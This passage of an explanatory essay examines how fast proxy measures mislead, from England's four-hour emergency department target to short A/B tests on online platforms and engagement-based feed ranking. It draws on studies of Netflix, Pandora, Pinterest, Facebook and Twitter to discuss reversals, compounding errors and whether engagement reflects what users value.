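Other evidence supports part of the finding. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) discusses a study by Jones and colleagues that used complete records from English emergency departments over two years. Among patients who needed a hospital bed, those who waited much longer than four hours were more likely to die. But in Australia, which introduced similar four-hour rules from 2009, a study of 16 hospitals found less overcrowding but was inconclusive on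 whether fewer patients died within 30 days, Open Forum reports.

### Why a crude deadline might still help

A pupil who spends longer on a lesson may learn more, but a patient waiting on a trolley for a bed gains nothing from an extra hour. When a long stay is mostly waiting, staff can shorten it considerably before they have to rush the examination. A department where nearly a quarter of patients stay longer than four hours probably has plenty of waiting to remove, so even a badly designed target may help. This is less likely in a department that already treats almost everyone within two hours.

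Without a target, departments may also undervalue speed. If a patient gets sicker because she waited too long and dies on a ward a week later, the doctors who kept her waiting may never hear about it. According to the NBER summary, it isn't clear whether hospitals fully account for the harm of waiting. A four-hour limit may be wrong for many patients and still be better than relying on the judgement of staff who underestimate that harm.

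A deadline also puts less pressure on workers than a rate does. A warehouse can always ask a picker for one more item an hour, but a hospital gets no extra credit for discharging a patient after two hours instead of three and a half. Once staff are confident of meeting the deadline, the target gives them no reason to rush.

The people who can shorten a wait often work elsewhere in the hospital. If the wards are full, an emergency doctor can't admit anyone however fast she works. In a 2017 debate, defenders of the target argued that it had "driven greater understanding of the whole urgent care pathway" (Medical Xpress, 2017). The target is a single number that everyone in the hospital knows, and managers could lose their jobs for missing it, so an emergency department has a strong argument when it asks another department for a bed.

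These benefits shrink when hospitals can't come close to meeting the deadline. Once a patient has waited four hours, the target no longer gives anyone a reason to treat her soon. Suppose 60 per cent of patients at one hospital leave after three hours and the rest after five. At another, 70 per cent leave after 3.9 hours and the rest after 13. The second hospital does better on the target, but its average wait is 6.6 hours, compared with 3.8 hours at the first.

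### The target today

The health service last met the 95 per cent standard in 2015. From May 2019, 14 hospital trusts tested alternatives and stopped reporting how many patients waited longer than four hours. According to NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026), their figures returned to the national statistics only in June 2023, so comparisons across those years need care. When Black wrote in 2022, NHS England was planning to abolish the target, but it did not do so.

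The standard is still officially 95 per cent, but the planning framework for 2026/27 to 2028/29 sets a lower objective of 82 per cent, according to Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* (2026). Hospitals had been aiming for 78 per cent by March 2026 and narrowly missed it, reaching 77.1 per cent (NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker*, April 2026).

The national figure includes minor injury units, where waits are usually shorter. In December 2025, 73.8 per cent of all patients left within four hours. The January edition of the tracker gives only 60.3 per cent for major and specialist emergency departments, which is the more relevant figure for someone with a suspected stroke.

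Rising attendance can also make performance look better than it is. NHS England announced in a September 2026 headline that emergency departments had seen record numbers of people within four hours during their busiest summer ever. In March 2026, 77.1 per cent of 2.43 million patients, or about 1.87 million, left within four hours. If attendance rose by 5 per cent and the share fell to 75 per cent, the number would rise to about 1.91 million, even though each patient would be less likely to leave on time. Attendance has kept growing, and October 2026 was the busiest month on record, with more than 2.5 million patients (NHS England, November 2026).

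The longest waits are the most worrying. In October 2025, 164,880 people, about one patient in nine, spent at least 12 hours in a major emergency department, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *‘It’s a political failure’* (2025). The College wants the government and NHS England to concentrate on these patients, but the four-hour percentage gives hospitals little reason to do so, because a 12-hour wait lowers it as much as a wait of four hours and one minute.

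## Fast signals for slow outcomes

An emergency department knows how long a patient stayed as soon as she leaves, but it may not learn for weeks whether the visit helped her. Online platforms have the same problem with almost every change they make. They want people to keep using the service for months or years, but they usually decide whether to keep a change after a week or two.

Platforms decide whether to adopt a new version mainly by A/B tests, which randomly assign some users to the new version and others to the current one, then compare the two groups. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 tests a year. They cite a survey of 13 organisations, which found that most tests last two weeks or less. Waiting a year for each result would be impractical,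 so platforms act on a fast signal.

### Two feeds

Suppose a video app is choosing between two feeds. Feed A gives each active user 10 sessions a week and keeps 98 per cent of its users each week. Feed B gives 11 sessions a week but keeps only 96 per cent. Nobody who leaves comes back. The table shows sessions per person who started on each feed, counting those who have left as zero.

| Week | A, this week | B, this week | A, running total | B, running total |
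|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 11.00 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 9.80 | 10.56 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 9.22 | 9.34 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| 6 | 9.04 | 8.97 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| 11 | 8.17 | 7.31 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 26 | 6.03 | 3.96 | 204.3 | 179.9 |
| 52 | 3.57 | 1.37 | 325.1 | 242.1 |

B leads on weekly sessions for five weeks, and its running total stays ahead until week 11. But people stay on A for 50 weeks on average and on B for 25, so the lifetime totals are 500 sessions per user for A and 275 for B. To match A, B would have to average 20 sessions a week.

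A two-week test would show B ahead by 9 per cent. Twice as many people would already have left B, and a test with about 1,100 users on each feed would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Real differences are usually much smaller. A feed that gave 10.5 sessions a week and kept 97.8 per cent of its users each week would also produce fewer sessions than A in the long run (477 per user against 500), but a test would need about 80,000 users on each feed to have the same chance of detecting its effect on retention. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, notes that most changes to digital products affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect.

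### How the error compounds

One wrong choice between two feeds might be tolerable, but the team will use the same rule for the next test. Suppose that every change raises sessions per active user by 10 per cent and adds two percentage points to the share of users who leave each week, as the move from A to B did. Each change would win its two-week test. By the end of week 10, when A's running total in the first comparison would still be behind B's, the team could have launched five such changes. Active users would then have about 16 sessions a week, but 12 per cent of them would leave each week, and the lifetime total would have fallen to 134.

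Later tests wouldn't reveal the earlier mistakes, because each one compares a new version with the current one, and both groups already have the previous changes. The people who minded those changes most have also left. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments can include too many very active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. A platform can keep a random group of users on the old version for months (a holdout), but this takes engineering time and denies those users any real improvements.

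Larger tests do not help either if the proxy is wrong. Chou simulated a team that launches a change whenever a proxy rises by a statistically significant amount. The larger the test, the more changes the team launched that had no effect on the outcome it cared about, unless the proxy and the outcome were perfectly correlated. A large test can detect a tiny but real rise in the proxy, and the team then launches the change.

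Ignoring the fast signal can still be worse than relying on it alone. One Netflix programme used clicks as a proxy for plays, the outcome the company cared about. Across 50 new versions of the product, about 60 per cent had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent did on plays. Chou estimates that deciding by clicks alone would gain Netflix more plays than deciding by plays alone, even in tests with 25 million people in each group, because many real improvements in plays are too small to detect. A weighted mix of the two did best, with roughly equal weights at 5 million people per group and about 90 per cent of the weight on plays at 25 million.

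### How often effects reverse

The two feeds show that a sign reversal is possible. To find out how common reversals are, Sigerson and colleagues used a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, and published the results in August 2026. Most participants did not think reversals were a widespread problem. They also thought that published work exaggerates them, because reversals make more interesting results.

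Some evidence supports relying on short-run results. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is a strict test for a reversal, because a clear early gain followed by a small or uncertain loss would not count. Google has found that the short-run effect is usually at least in the same direction as the long-run effect.

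Even if reversals are rare, a company that runs enough tests can see them often. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year. If one in a thousand reversed, there would be more than 25 reversals a year, though the company would launch only some of those changes.

According to the workshop, reversals are more common in changes to how a platform assesses the quality or relevance of content, in aggressive monetisation of games, and in some pricing experiments. The best-documented cases concern quality and relevance.

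| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more impressions after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of a holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
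| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | More effort refining searches | Less frequent visits |

Facebook's quality terms lowered the ranking of posts that its software classed as poor. The most important ones targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. A reader clicks on a tempting headline before she knows whether the article is any good. It may take months of disappointing articles before she opens the app less often, and in the meantime each click counts in the post's favour.

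In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013), Song, Shi and Fu found that when a Bing experiment made search results less relevant, people had to refine their searches more to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Anyone who measured success by the number of searches would have mistaken the extra effort for an improvement. Measuring visits sooner would not have fixed this, because the number of searches rises when people struggle to find what they need as well as when they like the service.

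These cases are convincing about the direction of the effect but give little detail. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes Facebook's one-month figure from an archive of internal documents and its two-year result from a 2023 book by Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from an account by Goodrow quoted in another book. None of these sources gives the size of the later effect, and Sigerson and colleagues give no effect sizes for the notification experiment. The workshop's paper cites no public experiment on games, so the evidence for that category is what participants said.

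A pricing test can mislead because of when it measures bookings. Airbnb found that short-run and long-run effects can have opposite signs because of "lead-day bias", where a lead day is a day between now and the night of the stay. Suppose a new pricing tool sets a high price for nights three months away and lowers it as they approach. A two-week test might record fewer bookings for those nights, even though hosts would later sell most of them at good prices.

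### When the effect keeps growing

A platform can misjudge an effect even when its sign never changes. The clearest evidence comes from Pandora, an American music-streaming service that plays advertisements between songs. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups. The group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Pandora kept each listener in the same group for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016 according to Reiley's registration of the trial (2018).

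More advertising on Pandora reduced listening, and the reduction kept growing. Goli and colleagues found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements as a month-long experiment would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took over a year.

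Growth like this can turn a gain in revenue into a loss. Suppose a service plays 10 per cent more advertisements per hour and earns the same amount from each. After a month, people listen 4 per cent less, so advertising revenue is 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056 times what it was, a gain of 5.6 per cent. If the fall in listening eventually triples to 12 per cent, revenue will be 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 times the original, a loss of 3.2 per cent. New subscriptions could offset some of the loss, since some listeners will pay to avoid advertisements.

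Return visits also respond slowly. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches its long-run size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15 per cent of it and a two-week test about 28 per cent. A small drop in visits that looks like noise after a week may therefore be the start of a drop nearly seven times as large.

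Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest added badges to its app to tell people that something new was waiting, the number of daily users rose by 7 per cent. The gain later fell to 2.5 per cent, in an experiment that ran for more than a year. Badges still brought people back, but if Pinterest had weighed the annoyance they caused against the early figure, it could have accepted too much annoyance for the lasting benefit.

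### Two weeks against nine at Netflix

The most systematic public evidence for acting early comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined tests of the company's personalisation algorithms, which together compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones. They checked whether launch decisions based on 14 days of data would match those based on 63 days, launching a version in either case if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

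For the early decision, a model predicted each member's 63-day average from her daily figures for the first 14 days, and the predictions were compared between the two groups. This method gives the true long-run effect only if the whole effect passes through the early figures. The early decision matched the day-63 decision about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions that the early rule would have launched, 79 per cent also qualified on day 63, and these made up 65 per cent of all the versions that qualified then. None of the versions it would have launched was significantly harmful by day 63.

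The 95 per cent figure overstates how well the early rule works, because most versions don't qualify under either rule. If the three percentages describe the same set of decisions, only about one version in ten qualified on day 63, so a rule that launched nothing would have matched the day-63 decision about 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 versions, roughly 100 would qualify on day 63. The early rule would launch about 82 versions, including 65 of those 100 and 17 that would not qualify.

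The early rule may still be worthwhile for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53 per cent more tests would make up for the good versions it misses, and that switching from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300 per cent more. The calculation assumes that additional tests cost almost nothing and that the new ideas are as good as the old ones. The second assumption may not hold for a team that has already tried its best ideas.

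Agreement between the 14-day and 63-day results is also weak evidence about effects that take longer. The first 14 days make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average, so the two measures share some of their data. On day 63, feed B would still be ahead of feed A, by 84.6 sessions to 83.1. A large enough test would therefore lead to the wrong decision, launching B, at both 14 and 63 days.

Netflix has since compared launch rules by the total gain each would have produced if the company had applied it throughout. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 123 past tests, and Netflix adopted a new proxy because of the results. The method is a sensible response to compounding because it judges a rule by the effect of using it repeatedly, but it can only be as good as the metric used to measure the gains.

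### What the experts' agreement leaves open

The workshop's participants had access to results that outsiders never see, so their view that reversals are rare deserves considerable weight. But they also said that there is little systematic public evidence. Long experiments are expensive, and platforms tend to reserve them for important changes. Teams usually end a test early if it shows a very large effect in either direction, so there are few long records of changes that looked bad at the start. Most of the paper's authors work for technology companies, which may bias their view but also gives them access to the results.

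A low rate of reversals in past tests may not last once a team starts optimising for the early signal. One participant described a platform that finds a correlation between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60. Somebody then sends every user a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but the people who return because of a notification differ from those who used to return unprompted, so day-60 engagement may not rise with it. This is the causal mechanism on Manheim and Garrabrant's list, and stronger optimisation pressure makes it more likely.

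In nearly all of these comparisons, the later outcome is still use of the service or revenue. YouTube, for example, looked at watch time after three weeks and again after three months. If a feed makes people anxious but keeps them coming back, its short-run and long-run effects on use have the same sign, so counting sign reversals won't reveal the problem. A longer test of the same metric can't establish whether continued use means that people benefit.

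### Building slower signals into ranking

Sometimes a platform can find a better signal that is still fast. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term. Watch time is available almost as soon as a click, and it at least reflects whether somebody abandons a video after ten seconds.

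Other systems learn directly from later outcomes. *Push Notifications*, a survey of engineering practice, describes how Twitter trained a model to set each user's notification limit. Twitter collected the outcomes after two months because people may open a flood of notifications at first and then respond less to them. An earlier Pinterest system predicted how many days a person would be active in the fifth week after unsubscribing from notifications. The engineers chose the fifth week because activity had settled by then and a longer wait would have slowed data collection.

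Pinterest's system then calculated a person's expected activity for each number of notifications n as p(n) × U + (1 − p(n)) × S(n), where p(n) is the chance that she unsubscribes, U is her activity if she does, and S(n) is her activity if she stays subscribed. Suppose Leah would be active on 4 days a week with three notifications and 4.2 days with seven, but only 1.5 days if she unsubscribed. If her chance of unsubscribing is 1 per cent with three notifications and 10 per cent with seven, her expected activity is 3.98 days with three and 3.93 with seven. A system based only on people who were still subscribed would send her seven. Pinterest sent 6 to 24 per cent fewer notifications, and engagement on the site rose by 1 to 3 per cent.

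Pinterest's newer system applies a similar idea to ranking. On Pinterest, people browse and save images called Pins, and tapping a Pin opens a close-up with related Pins below it. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted the ranking to favour Pins that bring people back over the following weeks. Return visits are too rare and come too late to train on directly, and it is hard to tell which of the hundreds of Pins a person saw prompted a return. So they looked for same-day behaviour that tends to come before a lasting return.

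The researchers began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would do so from about a thousand features of a single day's behaviour. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the model would rank the first as more likely to do so 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

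Clicks were the easiest signal to collect but among the least reliable, because their link to return visits depended on how the researchers measured them. When they compared a person's total clicks on Pins with her own history, more clicking seemed to predict a return. But someone who sees more Pins will click more often even if few of them interest her. When they divided her clicks by the number of Pins she had seen, a higher rate than usual went with a lower chance of return. Saving Pins and exploring long chains of related ones went with a higher chance of return under both methods.

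Wang and colleagues turned these findings into what they call downstream rewards. One adds up the valuable actions that follow a recommendation, such as saves and downloads, and gives less weight to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, two saves worth 1 point each, one on the next step and one two steps after that, would add up to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 points. Another reward favours Pins that people engage with outside their established interests. A penalty applies when someone opens a close-up, leaves it within about a second and does nothing useful afterwards.

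The ranking model predicts most of these signals separately, then adds the predictions together with different weights. Suppose it predicts an immediate action with probability 0.30 for one Pin and 0.25 for another, so the first Pin would rank higher on immediate action alone. The model also predicts a downstream reward of 0.10 for the first and 0.30 for the second, and a quickly abandoned close-up with probability 0.20 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 on these three predictions, the first Pin scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.375, so the second ranks higher. Pinterest tunes the real weights to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement roughly the same.

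The gains were small but statistically significant. Rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of successful sessions (those with at least one action, such as a save or a search) by 0.36 per cent. It also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent, which is a lot of people on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Successful sessions also rose when Pinterest added similar rewards to its notifications and related Pins.

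Pinterest would have kept a harmful version of its penalty for abandoned close-ups if it had stopped measuring when the overall figures looked good. It initially set the threshold at one second for everyone, and overall results on the home feed improved. Longer measurement showed that less active users were visiting less and doing less when they came. Their behaviour changed at around half a second instead of one, so the penalty had been applied to Pins that some of them may have liked. The new feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of the app. With separate thresholds for less active and more active users, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent in a month-long test, and the trend in visits was positive for both groups.

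All of these rewards are still fast signals. Pinterest picked them because they had preceded lasting returns in an observational study, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the study's link between longer sessions and quicker returns doesn't establish cause. When Goli and colleagues checked observational methods against the true long-run effects in Pandora's experiment, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Pinterest's A/B tests are better evidence, but they lasted about a month, by which time a ranking change may have reached only half its eventual effect on visits. They also count more time in the app as an improvement, so someone who came to find one recipe and was still scrolling 40 minutes later raises the figure whether or not she is glad she stayed.

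## Engagement and what users value

Other platforms besides Pinterest treat extra time in an app as a gain. Instagram's software predicts how long each person will spend on each post, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

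One argument for this practice is that people generally choose what is good for them, and their use of a service records their choices, so a feed that people use more must be doing them more good. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Revealed preferences are often the better guide. For example, a man who says he loves opera but hasn't gone in ten years probably doesn't want tickets.

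The argument fails if people often choose things they wouldn't want on reflection. It also fails if their use reflects something other than choice, such as habit, or if they use a service only because everyone they know is on it.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. For example, if a video appeals to a user's impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue.

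The model has three main quantities. While Nadia is still interested, the average value of a video to her reflective self is v. The chance that she is still interested after each video is q. The chance that a video hooks her impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". With every video, she also gives up the value of whatever else she could have been doing, which we can set at 1.

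Her visit has two parts. Her reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and she gains v − 1 from each. After that she gets nothing from the videos, but she keeps watching for as long as they hook her impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her 1. The totals are:

- Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Value of visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

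Moreishness therefore raises engagement by the same amount it lowers value. The table shows the results for q = 0.9 and v = 1.5.

| Moreishness, p | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (she stops coming) | 0 |

If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, a user's visits would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement gives the user zero value.

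Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform left p at zero and found videos that held Nadia's interest for 14 items instead of 10, her visit would be worth 7. A visit of 14 videos can therefore be worth 7 or 1, and the platform can't tell which from its length.

Moreish content is not always bad, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose that v rises by 0.4 times p. Visits are then worth most to the user when p is one half. They last 11 videos and are worth 6, more than they would be worth with no moreishness. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, when visits last between 18 and 19 videos and are worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content to party food. A host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does no harm, but a host who keeps refilling the crisps may wrongly assume that guests want whatever they eat.

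The model counts only what the reflective self values, which is a moral assumption. Nadia's impulsive self also gets something from the last few videos, and a hedonist would want to know how they felt before dismissing them. The model also assumes that Nadia correctly predicts the value of her visits, so she stays away if visiting would harm her. If p were really 0.9 but she thought it was 0.8, she would expect each visit to be worth 1 and keep coming back, although each would leave her worse off by 4 on average.

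### Limits and habits

Some people do misjudge themselves in this way. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Over twelve weeks, those given the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a fall of about 16 per cent. Setting limits was optional, and they would have had no reason to do it if they had wanted to spend all of that time on their apps.

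The researchers paid another group about $2.50 for each hour they cut, for roughly three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This is evidence that use is partly habit, so how much someone uses an app today depends in part on how much she used it last month, whatever she thinks of it now. If a platform raises use for a month, for any reason, use will tend to be higher afterwards, and the platform's operators may mistake the increase for approval.

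Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on their model of how people form habits, and people who volunteer for a study of screen time may worry about it more than most. Even if the true share is only half as large, a large part of the engagement platforms record is use that people would rather have avoided. The model does not attribute the other 69 per cent of use to self-control problems.

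Ranking systems can also be wrong about ordinary interests, because a click on one post is weak evidence that someone wants many more like it. In Harvard's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the researcher Emily Weinstein describes a 17-year-old whose feed showed her posts about school proms every time she refreshed it. The teenager understood why, but she wanted to see something else.

### Life without Facebook

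The most direct way to test whether people benefit from a service is to have them stop using it and see what happens. Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They then paid a random group of those willing to do it for $102 or less to deactivate their accounts.

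Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People watched more television alone and spent more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Their self-reported wellbeing, including happiness, life satisfaction and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it.

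A much larger trial around the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) report that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations compared with leaving for only the first week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04. These are averages over tens of thousands of people, so a few could have benefited a lot while most benefited little.

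The results cast doubt on the claim that more use means more benefit, because people demanded about $100 to stop using Facebook, even though stopping made them slightly happier. Perhaps they overestimated how much they would miss it, which would explain why they later valued it less. Or perhaps Facebook gives people things that questions about mood don't measure, such as news. Someone who thinks being informed is good in itself could accept both findings and still think the people who left had lost something.

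Deactivation studies also measure the wrong quantity for judging a ranking system. They compare all of someone's use with none, whereas a change to the ranking adds or removes a few minutes. At 15 videos a visit, Nadia gains 5 from the videos she wants and loses 5 on the rest, so researchers who took the app away would find no effect on her welfare and might conclude that the app was harmless. But a shorter visit would have been much better for her than either the long visit or none.

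### Services that people wish nobody had

Even someone with perfect self-control might use a service that makes her life worse. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth call this a product market trap. For their 2023 working paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake.

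The average user wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed, which by the usual reasoning means that both apps are worth a good deal to their users. When the researchers asked about leaving together with the other students, users were willing to pay an average of $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram.

Both answers make sense if being the only one without the app is worse than having it. A student with the average answers for TikTok is $28 worse off when everybody uses it, including her, than when nobody does. If she then leaves by herself, she misses the jokes and the plans and loses another $59, which leaves her $87 worse off than if nobody used it. So she stays, and her use reveals a real preference, but only between staying and leaving alone, both of which are worse for her than nobody using the app. Bursztyn and his co-authors estimate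 that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if nobody around them used the app.

No amount of data on individual use could show this, because each student chooses sensibly given what the others do. A/B tests couldn't show it either, because they take only a few people off the app at a time while everyone else stays on it.

The estimates come from students, who may fear missing out more than older people do. Four weeks without an app also differs from a world where it doesn't exist, since other services would replace it and might be no better. And people may have enjoyed voting against TikTok in a survey where a mass shutdown was unlikely. But the gap between the two prices is large, and the answers fall in the order one would expect if people mainly use these apps to keep up with each other.

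### What Twitter's ranking added

The same question applies to the choice between feeds within a service. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to fetch the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each had come from, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

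Ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and people felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27. Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left people with a lower opinion of their opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to be happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

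| Kind of tweet | How much more people wanted the ranked tweets than the recent ones |
|---|---|
| All tweets | +0.06 standard deviations |
| Political tweets | −0.18 standard deviations |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply shows people what they hate. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, but their stated preferences suggest that it gave them only slightly more of what they wanted, and less of it on politics.

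Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they had said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But hostility fell mostly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Choosing tweets by users' stated preferences also meant that they saw fewer from political opponents.

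When Milli and colleagues used hostility only to break ties between tweets that a person wanted equally, the feed became much less hostile without the tilt towards that person's own political side. The study's choice of tweets was narrow, since Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling through them.

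### Changing the feed for weeks

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those moved to chronological feeds spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

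Some of the things that critics dislike got worse without the ranking, and the researchers detected no political benefit from the lower engagement. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the results may not apply to the ordinary feed. The study also measured mainly political outcomes, so it may have missed other benefits, such as users being glad to have an extra half-hour a week.

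*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, suggests why switching a ranking off may do so little. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved to the ranked feed used X more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't have the opposite effect. Users had followed conservative activists that the ranked feed showed them, and they kept following those accounts after the switch.

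A feed's ranking influences which accounts a person follows, although researchers treat those follows as her own considered choice. This complicates any comparison with a chronological feed, including Milli and colleagues' audit, because the chronological feed still shows posts from accounts she chose under the old ranking's influence. Her list of accounts may take months to reflect anything else.

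Other trials keep the ranking and change what it favours. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic actions. It moved these posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The extension worked without X's cooperation, so outsiders can now test rankings that a platform has no commercial reason to try. But warmth towards opponents isn't the same as the user's own welfare, since it benefits society as much as her.

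Khambatta and colleagues (2023) came closest to measuring that. In an experiment with 6,488 people, they compared recommendations based on what each person tended to choose with recommendations based on what each person said they would ideally choose. The second kind got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off afterwards, thought their time was better spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. The two-selves model predicts this pattern when the items people click most readily aren't the valuable ones. However, the study measured how people felt soon after using an experimental system, and people can easily feel good about having read something they think is good for them.

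### When behaviour is the better guide

Personalisation still has value. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, too many for anyone to look through. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that viewing would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to the kind of recommender it used a decade ago, 12 per cent if it recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random. The older recommender and the popularity list would also narrow the range of what people watch. The biggest gains from targeting went to titles that appeal strongly to a sizeable minority.

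These are gains in engagement, so they can't by themselves answer an objection to using engagement as a measure of value. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to estimate how much the recommendations are worth to viewers. Such an estimate is difficult partly because a subscriber pays nothing extra for another episode, so watching it doesn't show how much she values it. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other was a paid contractor.

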